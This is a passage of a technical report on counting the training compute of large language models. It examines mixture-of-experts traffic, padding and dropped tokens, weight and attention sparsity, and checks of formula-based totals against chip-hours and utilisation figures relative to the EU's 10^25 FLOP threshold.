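NVIDIA reports that without optimization the exchanges can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Faster exchange software reduced this to 30–40%, and scheduling the chips to calculate on one portion of the data while they send another brought it below 5%. All else equal, a run that spends 60% of its time on exchanges takes more than twice as long as one that spends 5%, although both perform the same number of operations. Calculating and sending at the same time requires part of each chip to manage the exchanges, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient in NVIDIA's tests.

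In the Apple study *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training*, Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024) argued that comparing models by operations or active parameters favors MoE models because it leaves out communication. When they compared models by training step time instead, the MoE models still did better. Turning a dense model into an MoE model of the same depth and width lengthened each step by 6% to 17%.

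Those percentages don't isolate the time added by traffic. Giving the 6.4-billion-parameter model 64 experts in some layers raised its active parameters by 17%, to 7.5 billion, and made each step only 13.6% longer, so the extra arithmetic could account for the whole slowdown. These models also had experts in only one layer out of four, so they exchanged far less data than DeepSeek-V3, which has them in 58 of 61 layers. NVIDIA's newer figures are a better guide to how much time traffic takes in a current model.

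Traffic also affects the use of finished models. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LatentMoE* that when 64 recent NVIDIA chips serve Qwen3-235B to many users, the exchanges take about nine times as long as the experts' calculations. They count only one of the three matrices in each expert, so the ratio is closer to three. To reduce traffic, they shrink each token's list of numbers before sending it and expand the result afterwards. This takes two extra matrices per layer, which add arithmetic for every token and so belong in the active count.

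### Capacity limits, padding and dropped tokens

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest almost untrained. The busy experts also need a large and unpredictable amount of memory. Lepikhin and colleagues dealt with this by giving each expert a fixed number of slots for tokens. The capacity factor expresses that number relative to an even split of tokens, so a factor of 1.25 gives each expert a quarter more slots than an even split would require.

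When an expert's slots are full, the layer drops any further tokens meant for it. A dropped token may still pass through its other expert. If both are full, the token skips the experts and continues to the next layer through the residual connection, a path that carries each token's numbers around the block. Unpopular experts have slots left over. If every expert's input must be the same size, the software fills the empty slots with zeros, which is called padding. The chip multiplies these zeros just as it would multiply a token's numbers.

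An example shows how far the resulting counts can differ. A router sends each of the 8,000 tokens in a batch to two of eight experts, which makes 16,000 expert passes (one expert processing one token). It assigns the experts 4,000, 3,000, 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,200, 1,000 and 800 tokens. An even split would give each expert 2,000 tokens, so a capacity factor of 1.25 gives each one 2,500 slots.

The most popular expert drops 1,500 tokens, the next drops 500, and the third is exactly full. Together the eight experts process 14,000 real passes. But the chips work through all 2,500 slots in each expert, full or empty, for a total of 20,000. The 6ND formula counts two passes for each token, or 16,000, which falls between the two.

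The results depend on the capacity factor. The last column assumes one expert per chip and shows how many passes the busiest chip must process, which determines how long the other chips wait.

| Setting | Useful passes | Dropped passes | Passes executed | Passes on the busiest chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor 1.0, padded | 12,500 | 3,500 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Capacity factor 1.25, padded | 14,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
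| Capacity factor 2.0, padded | 16,000 | 0 | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| No limit, no padding | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

With padding, the number of passes executed is the formula's figure times the capacity factor, however uneven the load, so anyone who knows the capacity factor can calculate it without knowing how often each expert was chosen. The number of dropped passes depends on the load and can be found only in the developer's logs.

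The table also shows that more arithmetic can take less time. At a capacity factor of 1.25, the chips execute 25% more passes than with no limit but finish in 2,500 units of time instead of 4,000. They save time partly by dropping tokens and partly by not having to wait for one overloaded expert.

Developers chose low capacity factors early on. *Switch Transformers* by Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), a Google study of models that send each token to one expert, tested factors of 1.0, 1.25 and 2.0 and found that these models did better with the two lower ones. The study also trained an older MoE design for comparison, and the researchers were surprised that lowering its capacity factor from 2.0 to 1.25 made it slightly slower. Du and colleagues also tried 1.25 instead of 2.0 during training. That removed three eighths of the expert slots but made training less than 5% faster, and accuracy fell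 slightly, so they kept 2.0.

GShard sometimes skips a token's second expert at random if that expert's weight is small, even when slots are free. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer uses the second expert only 60% of the time. "Two experts per token" is therefore a maximum for such a model, and an exact count would use the average number of passes per token.

### Training without dropped tokens

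Newer systems mostly avoid dropping tokens. MegaBlocks, a training system from 2023, divides the experts' work into small blocks and gives each expert as many as its tokens require, so no expert needs a fixed limit. NVIDIA's software now also processes every token by default, but it still offers a capacity limit, which keeps memory use predictable early in training, when the router has learned little. Fixed sizes also let the software prepare a whole training step in advance, so the chips wait less for instructions. A developer may therefore use a limit for part of a run, and an estimate that includes padding should treat that part separately.

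Even without a limit, some padding remains. Chips multiply matrices in blocks, and calculations with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers require input sizes that are multiples of 16 or 32. NVIDIA rounds each expert's token count up to a multiple of 128 to simplify the next steps. In the example, this would turn 16,000 passes into 16,512, an increase of 3.2%. The effect is greater when experts receive few tokens at a time, since an expert with 130 tokens would process 256. Some newer routines skip the padding, so the rounded figure is an upper bound on the arithmetic the chips execute.

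Avoiding drops doesn't make the load even. In the example, the busiest chip works through 4,000 passes while the others finish early and wait. Eight chips could have completed 32,000 passes in that time and completed 16,000, so they were busy half the time. Developers use several methods to reduce the imbalance:

- **A penalty during training.** Lepikhin and colleagues add a term to the error that grows as the load becomes more uneven, so training pushes the router towards an even split. The penalty takes very little arithmetic, but it also pulls the router away from the experts that would predict best.
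- **Adjusting the scores.** DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a number added to each expert's score when the router picks the top eight. The software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones as training proceeds. The weights for combining results still come from the original scores. Elango and colleagues used this method together with a small penalty for their larger test models.
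- **Letting experts pick tokens.** In the models of Krajewski and colleagues, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it until it has its share. The load is then exactly even, but some tokens pass through more experts than others.
- **Copying busy experts.** NVIDIA's software can place temporary copies of popular experts on chips with time to spare and divide the tokens between them.

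None of these methods changes the count much. If copying spread the example's load perfectly, each chip would handle 2,000 passes and the layer would finish in half the time, but the total would still be 16,000 passes. Copying adds traffic between chips, because the copies' parameters have to be sent to the other chips and the gradients sent back.

NVIDIA's benchmarks force the router to spread tokens evenly across experts. One of them reports 368 trillion operations per second on each H100 for DeepSeek-V3. A real run with uneven load will be slower on the same chips, so using the published figure would overstate its speed.

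### Which passes belong in the total

An architecture-based estimate gives 16,000 passes in every row of the table, because it uses only the number of tokens and the number of experts per token. A developer who logged the dropped tokens could correct the estimate to 14,000 at a capacity factor of 1.25.

A hardware-based estimate of a run's compute can depend on how someone measured utilisation. If they counted the operations that the chips executed, the estimate includes padding, so it is 20,000 for the padded run and 16,000 for the run without limits. If they calculated utilisation from the 6ND formula, the estimate is 16,000 for both. If they assumed a typical utilisation from another run, the estimate can count idle chip time as work. The section on chip-hours covers this problem.

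The differences are smaller for a whole model because only the routed experts have padding or dropped tokens. Routed experts make up 56% of DeepSeek-V3's active parameters. If DeepSeek had used a capacity factor of 1.25 with full padding, the chips would have executed about 14% more operations than the standard estimate of six per active parameter per token. Dropping an eighth of the passes, as in the example, would have reduced the useful operations by about 7%.

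The argument for counting padding is that the chips perform these operations. A rule that covers all computation used in training has no obvious exception for multiplying by zero. A total that includes padding is also easier to compare with hardware measurements. Excluding padding requires the developer to say which operations were useful, and an outsider has little chance of checking that.

The argument against counting padding is that it has no effect on the model. Two developers could train identical models on identical data, and one could report a higher total only because its software fills empty slots with zeros. Either could change its figure by switching software. A compute threshold is meant to indicate roughly what a model can do, which padding doesn't change. Activation recomputation doesn't change it either, and the European Commission doesn't require developers to count recomputation.

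The case against counting padding in the main figure seems stronger, especially since the formula already excludes it and gives a result outsiders can reproduce. But the padded total should appear next to the main figure when a model is close to a threshold, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at only 3% below 10^25. If routed experts account for the same share of compute in that model as in DeepSeek-V3, padding equal to about 5.5% of the expert passes would bring the total up to the threshold.

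Dropped tokens call for less caution. A developer who ignores them uses 16,000 instead of 14,000, which overstates the useful work. Subtracting them is reasonable if the logs cover the whole run. A drop rate taken only from the end of training is likely to be too low, because routers are usually least balanced at the start.

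## Zeroed weights, skipped layers and sparse attention

Developers can set some of a model's weights (the parameters in its matrices) to zero, let tokens skip whole layers, or limit attention to a small part of the text. These techniques are all called sparsity, and they lower training compute only if the chips actually skip the unneeded calculations. Chips can still multiply zeros, as they do when an expert has too few tokens and its input is padded.

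### Zeros that the chip skips

Setting individual weights to zero inside a matrix is called fine-grained sparsity. The best-supported form is the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how NVIDIA's chips use it. If four consecutive weights are 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.3, the chip stores only 0.8 and −0.3 and their positions. It uses the positions to select the first and fourth of the four inputs, so it does two multiplications instead of four.

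This can nearly double the speed on large matrices, and NVIDIA quotes doubled peak speeds for it, which matter for chip-hour estimates. The gain is often smaller. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.7 times in finished language models at the lowest number precision. In *Mind the Approximation* (2026), a vision model with the 2:4 pattern ran at half the speed of the dense version on an H100. A slower run than expected therefore doesn't prove that the chip multiplied the zeros.

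Training is harder to speed up than inference because it requires three multiplications for each weight matrix, and the pattern naturally suits only one. The chip needs the zeros to lie along the direction in which it adds up products. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the pattern no longer lines up in the backward pass, which uses the transposed matrix. The multiplication that produces the weights' gradients combines the layer's inputs with the gradients of its outputs, so it doesn't involve the weights.

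*Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024) avoids both problems by using the same sparse weights in the forward and backward passes and setting half of the output gradients to zero in a way that keeps them correct on average. All three multiplications then need half the arithmetic.

### Zeros that the chip multiplies

Training methods often zero the least useful weights, which leaves zeros scattered across the matrix. Ordinary chips have no shortcut for multiplying by scattered zeros. Most software keeps the full matrix and applies a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that sets the unwanted weights to zero, and the chip then multiplies every entry, including the zeros.

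Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026), in *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, timed the difference on a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix with 95% scattered zeros. The masked version took 194 milliseconds, twice as long as the matrix with no zeros (97 milliseconds), presumably because applying the mask is extra work. Their own software, which stores and multiplies only the non-zero weights, took 15 milliseconds. However, these tests processed one input at a time, while large training runs process millions of tokens per batch. The software is meant for small batches, and at a batch size of four an older library was already faster on large matrices.

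### Does a multiplication by zero count?

Erben and colleagues propose counting only operations on non-zero parameters, which means lowering N in the 6ND formula to the number of non-zero weights. They reason that sparsity reduces computation, and they give the 2:4 pattern as an example. The table applies their rule to the 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, which has 100 million weights, and compares the result with the operations the chip performs for each training token.

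| Matrix | Non-zero weights (millions) | Operations by the rule (millions) | Operations executed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zeros | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| 2:4, skipped in all three multiplications | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| 2:4, skipped in the forward pass only | 50 | 300 | 500 |
| 95% scattered zeros, skipped | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 95% scattered zeros, masked | 5 | 30 | 600 |

The rule is exact when the chip skips the zeros in both the forward and backward passes. If the chip skips them only in the forward pass, the rule's count is 40% too low. For the masked matrix, the count is a twentieth of the computation the chip performs.

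The rule is still defensible, because a weight held at zero, like padding, adds nothing to the output. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of language models, one dense and one with a growing share of masked weights. When both models in a pair had the same average number of non-zero parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, they ended with similar prediction error.

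But the masked multiplications did take place, and some of them matter. Several training methods use the gradients of zeroed weights to decide which ones to bring back, so that arithmetic does shape the model. The non-zero count also depends on a history of masks that only the developer has, whereas anyone can read the full size of the matrices from the configuration. It seems better to lower N only where the chips skip the zeros, and to report the non-zero figure separately where they don't. (Padding got the opposite answer because the standard formula already leaves it out, and it involves far less work than a mask can hide.)

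### When the zeros change during training

In the training that Jin and colleagues studied, a model starts dense and loses its smallest weights in steps. After comparing 80 schedules and settings, they recommend spending 25% of the compute on the full model, 50% on the period of removal and 25% on the sparse model that remains. Because steps get cheaper as weights disappear (at least on paper), a run that ends with 80% zeros spends about 10%, 40% and 50% of its tokens on these three phases. The model keeps about half its weights on average during the removal phase, so its average size is

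0.10 × 100% + 0.40 × 50% + 0.50 × 20% = 40% of the starting size

which agrees with the figure they report. The final count is only half of that. For a model that starts with 1 billion removable weights and trains on 100 billion tokens, the 6ND formula gives:

- 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP with the final count of 200 million;
- 2.4 × 10^20 with the average of 400 million;
- 6.0 × 10^20 with the starting count.

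Jin and colleagues used masks, so their chips performed the amount of computation given in the last line. They warn that at 80% zeros, actual compute may be up to five times their estimate. The ratio reaches five only if the model is sparse from the start, and it is 2.5 on the recommended schedule.

Theoretical operation counts for sparse training can be far below the number of operations executed. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) sets out the usual counting convention. If a forward pass takes S operations in the sparse model and D in the dense one, an ordinary training step takes 3S, and a step that also computes gradients for the zeroed weights takes 2S + D. RigL, a well-known method, computes these extra gradients only occasionally. If 10% of the weights are non-zero and one step in a hundred includes the extra gradients, RigL should take about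 10% of the operations of dense training.

Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *BARTER*, counted the operations RigL takes to train small image classifiers with standard software. Dense training took 7.09 billion operations per image, and so did RigL and four other sparse methods, whether 10% or 70% of the weights were non-zero. The paper's own method cuts unused rows and columns out of the matrices, so the chip multiplies smaller ones. With 10% of the weights non-zero, it took 0.75 billion operations per image, and each pass through the data took 12 seconds instead of 69.

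One of the other methods, S²ViTE, used more than nine times as many operations to produce a model the same size as theirs, 0.48 million parameters. The final parameter counts therefore can't distinguish the two training runs.

Some methods need more arithmetic than dense training. *Advancing Weight and Channel Sparsification with Enhanced Saliency* (2025) describes DCIL, which runs two forward and backward passes per step and takes 5D + S, compared with 3D for a dense model. When 90% of the weights are zero, DCIL takes 70% more arithmetic than dense training to produce a model a tenth of the size.

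### Tokens that skip layers

In a mixture-of-depths model, a router selects which tokens a layer processes. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), the router scores each token at each routed layer. The highest-scoring tokens pass through the layer's attention and feed-forward block, and the rest bypass both unchanged. The chip does less arithmetic because it receives fewer tokens to multiply.

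The developer fixes the number of places in advance, so total compute is known before training starts. In the best version that Raposo and colleagues found, every other layer processes only 12.5% of the tokens, and the remaining layers process all of them. On average, a token therefore uses (100% + 12.5%) ÷ 2, or 56%, of the layers' parameters. That average is the right N, as it is for models that use a varying number of experts. Using all the parameters would overstate the layers' compute by 78%.

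When tokens skip a layer, attention compute in that layer falls further than the parameter count suggests, because the remaining tokens can't attend to the ones that skipped. Processing half the tokens leaves a quarter of the comparisons between tokens, and processing an eighth leaves a sixty-fourth, or 1.6%. The 6ND formula doesn't account for this, so attention needs a separate estimate if the training sequences are long. The router adds little compute because it multiplies each token by a single list of weights, about 1,000 parameters in a layer that has 12 million.

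### Attention that reads only part of the text

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an attention method that takes less compute than comparing each token with every earlier one. A small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The main attention's compute therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, but the indexer's compute still grows with the square.

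DeepSeek trained this model on 943.7 billion tokens in sequences of 128,000. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, the 6ND formula gives 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for that stage, with or without selection. Full attention would have added about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, based on the 980 billion operations per token calculated earlier for V3 at this length. Selection removes most of that, since each token attends to 2,048 others instead of 65,000 on average. The indexer, like attention, multiplies tokens by one another, so no choice of N can account for its scoring.

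*DeepSeek-V4* gives enough detail to calculate how much compute the selection takes in V4-Pro. Some of the model's layers merge every four tokens into one entry, score all the entries and attend to the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Every layer also attends directly to the latest 128 tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers with selection and 20 without in the smaller V4-Flash, excluding the first two layers. If V4-Pro alternates in the same way, it has 30 layers with selection and 31 without.

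Scoring an entry takes 64 heads × 128 numbers × 2 operations, or about 16,000 operations. Attending to it takes 128 heads × 512 numbers × 4 operations, or about 262,000. The multiplier is 4 instead of 2 because each head uses the entry twice, once for the comparison and once for the result. Scoring takes one-sixteenth as many operations per entry, but the model has to score every entry.

| Forward pass of V4-Pro, billions of operations per token | Sequences of 64,000 | Sequences of 1 million |
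|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 98 | 98 |
| Scoring entries (30 layers) | 4 | 64 |
| Attending to the selected entries (30 layers) | 9 | 9 |
| Attention in the other 31 layers | 3 | 34 |
| *The 30 layers without selection, for comparison* | *65* | *1,032* |

Selection saves a lot of arithmetic at both lengths, but once a token has more than about 74,000 others before it, choosing which of them to attend to takes more arithmetic than attending to them. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing one layer's choices in other layers, in which case an estimate should count scoring only in the layers that do it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has a hierarchical indexer, which needs a separate calculation.

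Training triples the compute in the attention rows as usual, but it may not triple the compute in the scoring row. In V3.2's sparse stage, the indexer learned only from the tokens it had selected, so its backward pass took much less compute than its forward pass.

The 6ND formula puts V4-Pro only 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so counting attention could also put it over. DeepSeek began training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, where attention takes up to 19 billion operations per token over the forward and backward passes. At that rate, attention would add 6% over all 33 trillion tokens and bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25. However, DeepSeek packs several documents into one sequence and stops them from attending to each other, so short documents need less computation. If each token could attend only to the latest 128, attention would add 2%. The longer sequences used later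 in training raise the total. To tell whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold, an outsider would need to know the number of tokens at each sequence length and the typical length of a document.

DeepSeek's efficiency figures don't help much with counting training compute. The company reports that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token at a context of 1 million tokens, but that figure is for running the model, not training it. It also converts operations into 8-bit equivalents, while Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

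Sparse attention can also be implemented with a mask. For short prompts, DeepSeek runs V3.2 in a masked mode that only simulates the selection, because this is faster. A developer that trained in such a mode would have to count full attention.

### What to change in the estimate

These questions show which part of an estimate to adjust:

1. Do the chips multiply full-sized matrices and mask the zeros? Change nothing, and use the full N.
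2. Do the chips skip the zeros, or has the developer cut the weights out? Lower N to the non-zero count, averaged over all training tokens. If only the forward pass skips them, lower only the two forward operations per parameter and keep the other four at full size.
3. Do tokens skip layers? Use the average number of parameters per token as N, and calculate attention from the number of tokens that enter each layer.
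4. Does attention select or merge tokens? Leave N alone. Add the operations per token for attention and for the selection step, separately for each sequence length used in training.

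## Checking the count against chip-hours

So far, every total has come from a model's design and its number of training tokens. If a developer gets either of these wrong, or misstates it, nothing in the calculation gives the error away. The chips offer a different starting point, because a chip can only do so much arithmetic in an hour. The hardware-based approach turns the length of a run into an estimate:

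training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of it that the chips achieved.

The European Commission tells developers to apply the formula separately to each period if the number of chips changed during training, then add up the results. If they used several types of chip, it tells them to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. Erben and colleagues propose that developers keep utilisation logs for the whole run and record the number format in use, since the peak speed depends on it. They would let regulators accept averages, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips and logs for each chip would be unwieldy.

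*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a European language model, shows how much too high an estimate can be without such records. The main training run lasted about 23 days on up to 512 A100 chips. Running all 512 throughout would have used about 283,000 chip-hours, but the developers report roughly 235,000 because they sometimes used fewer chips. Utilisation averaged about 21% and peaked at 31%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the A100's 16-bit peak as 312 trillion operations per second. With that peak, the reported hours and average utilisation give 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The maximum number of chips and the highest utilisation would give 9.8 × 10^22, almost 80% more.

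### DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million hours on H800 chips for the main training run. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak, 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed for all those hours, the chips would have performed

(2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The 6ND formula with active parameters gave 3.3 × 10^24, so it implies a utilisation of 35%.

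Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report a utilization of 38.94%, also measured against the 16-bit peak. Their figure is higher because it includes attention comparisons. Adding these brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, or 39% utilization, which matches their figure. Their other figure, 43.73%, also includes the half of the attention grid that the model discards, and it matches a count that includes that half.

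The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The reported 2.664 million hours is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times DeepSeek's reported 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, so the company probably multiplied a training speed by a token count instead of adding up the hours the run took. The speed that Zhao and colleagues report also works out at 180,000 hours per trillion tokens. The chip-hours and the utilisation therefore seem to reflect the same training speed, and they would agree even if the run had stopped for a week.

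The chip-hours still rule out the total-parameter count, even without a utilisation figure. With total parameters, the formula gave 6.0 × 10^25, more than six times what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak, but the count is still more than three times that higher limit.

However, we can't tell from the chip-hours alone whether V3 stayed below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Running the chips at their 8-bit peak for all those hours would come to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the answer depends on utilisation.

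### Matching the peak speed to the arithmetic

An outsider who knows V3's chip-hours but not its utilisation might assume 40%, a reasonable guess for well-run 16-bit training. Their compute estimate then depends on which peak speed they take from the chip's data sheet.

| Peak speed used | Trillion operations per second | FLOP at full use | FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
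| 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit "with sparsity" | 3,958 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The last row puts V3 over the EU threshold. Data sheets often give the doubled speed that applies only to matrices with the 2:4 pattern of zeros, which V3 does not use. Skipping whole experts, as V3 does, doesn't make the chip multiply any faster. The 16-bit peak "with sparsity" is also 1,979 trillion, so either mistake can produce a result of 7.6 × 10^24.

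The doubled peak needs care even for a run that does use the 2:4 pattern, because it counts skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. Erben and colleagues recommend switching to the sparse peak for such runs, but they also want to count only operations on non-zero weights. These recommendations are consistent only if the utilisation figure excludes the skipped operations.

Which peak is right for V3? The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes mixed-precision training, in which different parts of the calculation use different number formats. The multiplications by most of the matrices ran in 8-bit, while attention comparisons, the output layer and the router kept 16 or 32 bits. By the counts from earlier sections, that is about 214 billion operations per token in 8-bit and 37 billion in the longer formats. Treating all of the latter as 16-bit, a chip at full speed would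 average

251 ÷ (214 ÷ 1,979 + 37 ÷ 989) ≈ 1,720 trillion operations per second

The calculation divides the number of operations by the time they take. Averaging the two speeds directly would give about 1,830, which is too high because the slower operations take up more of the time. Additions and other small 32-bit steps hardly matter, and Erben and colleagues advise looking only at the matrix multiplications.

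Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak, 22% of the blended peak and 19% of the 8-bit peak. A measured utilisation therefore has to be multiplied by the peak it was measured against, even if the chips ran in another format. Erben and colleagues recommend the peak for the format used in training. For V3 that is the 8-bit peak, and multiplying it by DeepSeek's published 39% would give a total of 7.4 × 10^24, twice the right figure.

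If the utilisation is a guess, both it and the peak should match the format used for most of the multiplications. Runs in 8-bit tend to reach a smaller share of their peak because the multiplications are faster, but the chips still spend much of the same time waiting for memory and for each other. For chips that run jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format and accept that the result may be too high. That is a sensible default for a regulator who wants to avoid undercounting, but combining that peak with a utilisation typical of 16-bit runs can double the count.

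### Three measurements called utilisation

"Utilisation" can also refer to different measurements. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes two of them. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations the model's design requires for a forward and a backward pass. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts everything the chips execute, including activation recomputation and any padding. With full recomputation, a run with an MFU of 39% would have an HFU of 52%, so using HFU instead of MFU to estimate compute from chip-hours would make the total a third higher.

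The method in that paper repeats only part of the attention calculation. HFU is then larger than MFU by a factor of 1 + s/6h, where s is the number of tokens the model reads at a time and h is its width. For 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, the difference is less than 3%. The difference between HFU and MFU therefore depends on how much the developer recomputed.

Monitoring software often reports a simpler figure, the share of time the chip was running any program. This figure is especially misleading for MoE models because their chips exchange so much data. DeepSeek reports that spreading V3's experts over several machines would have required about as much time for communication as for computation, and it set aside 20 of each chip's processor blocks to handle the traffic. Those blocks also run programs, so the figure counts a chip as busy even when it is only moving tokens.

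Zhao and colleagues give timings that show the size of the error. A training step took 19.93 seconds, of which the chips spent 2.06 waiting for their turn in the sequence of layers. A monitor would have shown them as busy for about 90% of the time, or more if it counted the waiting programs as well. This is what each measurement gives for V3's chip-hours at the 16-bit peak:

| What the percentage measures | Value for V3 | Resulting FLOP |
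|---|---|---|
| Model operations, active parameters only | 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Model operations, with attention comparisons | 39% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Executed operations | about 42% | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Time busy | about 90% | 8.5 × 10^24 |

The executed figure is an estimate that adds the multi-token-prediction module and DeepSeek's partial recomputation to the figure in the row above. If calculated with the 8-bit peak, the busy-time figure would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

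MFU looks like the best choice, since it leaves out waiting and repeated work. But it can't provide an independent check, because of how developers calculate it:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak speed)

Putting this expression for MFU into the hardware-based formula cancels the chips and the peak speed. This leaves operations per token × tokens per second × seconds, which is operations per token times the number of tokens, the same as the architecture-based count. If a developer had mistakenly counted only half the active parameters, the calculated MFU would also be halved, and the two approaches would still agree.

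Not every MFU uses the active parameter count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training and inference systems, uses total parameters when the active count is unavailable. For V3, that would give a utilisation of 628%, an obvious error. For Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, it would turn a true utilisation of 20% into 72%, which is suspiciously high but not impossible. Erben and colleagues say that the hardware-based approach accounts for MoE sparsity naturally. This is true if the utilisation is measured on the chips, but an MFU already depends on which parameter count was used to calculate it.

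Measuring operations while the program runs avoids this problem. For Google's TPU chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* takes the number of operations logged by a profiler, a program that records what the chip does, and divides it by the time the chips spent on those operations. Because that time excludes waiting, multiplying the resulting percentage by all the hours of a run would overstate the total.

### When the hours include restarts

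Beam, an MoE model from the AI company Reflection, has unusually complete records. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the main run took 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or 3.23 million chip-hours. The developers trained mostly in 16-bit precision, for which they use a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second per chip. If every chip had run at that peak throughout, the total would have been 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

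The architecture-based count is much lower. The published 23.4 billion active parameters include the input embedding, as multiplying out the configuration shows. Without that lookup table the count is 22.65 billion, and 23.8 trillion tokens give 3.2 × 10^24. The report offers several percentages to set against this:

| Utilisation | Time it applies to | Resulting FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, during steady running | all 21.9 days | 5.5 × 10^24 |
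| 18%, averaged over all executed steps | all 21.9 days | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 18% | the productive 77% of 21.9 days | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 18% | 77% of 20.2 days | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The first row is 70% too high because the chips were not running steadily for much of the time. Training stopped and recovered 103 times. The median restart took about ten minutes, and the chips then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. This slow recovery lowers the average utilisation to 18%. The stoppages don't affect that average, which covers only the time in which the chips were training. They are counted through the 77% figure, which is the share of time spent on steps that survive in the final model. The rest of the time went on stoppages and on steps that the chips computed but lost in a crash, which the developers had to repeat.

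The last row is there because the report is ambiguous about which period to use. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, which leaves 20.2. The definition of the 77% suggests the longer period, but the shorter one gives a result within about 3% of the architecture-based count, instead of 12%.

Erben and colleagues expected chip failures to have little effect on compute estimates, because frequent failures during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only about 1%. But the effect depends on the developer. In Beam's run, the productive share was 73% until a set of fixes raised it to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

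In Beam's later training on long texts, MFU can miss much of the work because Reflection's formula leaves out attention comparisons. These comparisons accounted for only about 2% of the total arithmetic in the main run. Reported MFU fell to 13.7% on sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on sequences of 512,000. If single documents filled the 512,000-token sequences, the comparisons would take more arithmetic than the calculations with the active parameters, so the 7.7% figure could leave out more than half of the work.

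### How closely the two approaches agree

Erben and colleagues report that the two approaches typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some of the inputs are guesses. They take this from a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, and add a comparison of models whose developers disclosed the necessary details, drawn from the database of the research organisation Epoch AI. They name no MoE model in their discussion. Evidence on utilisation is also thin. When Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

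One of the European Commission's own examples falls far outside that range. Its guidelines describe an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The chip-hours match those in Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card. Meta says that model has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's figure.

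The assumed 50% MFU explains part of this gap. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project that trained Turkish legal models, measured an MFU of about 20% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, also on H100s. At 20%, the Commission's example would come to 2.6 × 10^23, still four times the formula's result. Perhaps Meta's hours also include work that the 6ND formula doesn't count because it wasn't part of training the final model.

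Dividing each architecture-based count by full use at the 16-bit peak shows how widely the implied utilisation varies:

| Model | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP at full use | Architecture-based FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | 2.66 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Beam (MoE) | 3.23 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (dense) | 0.37 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 5% |

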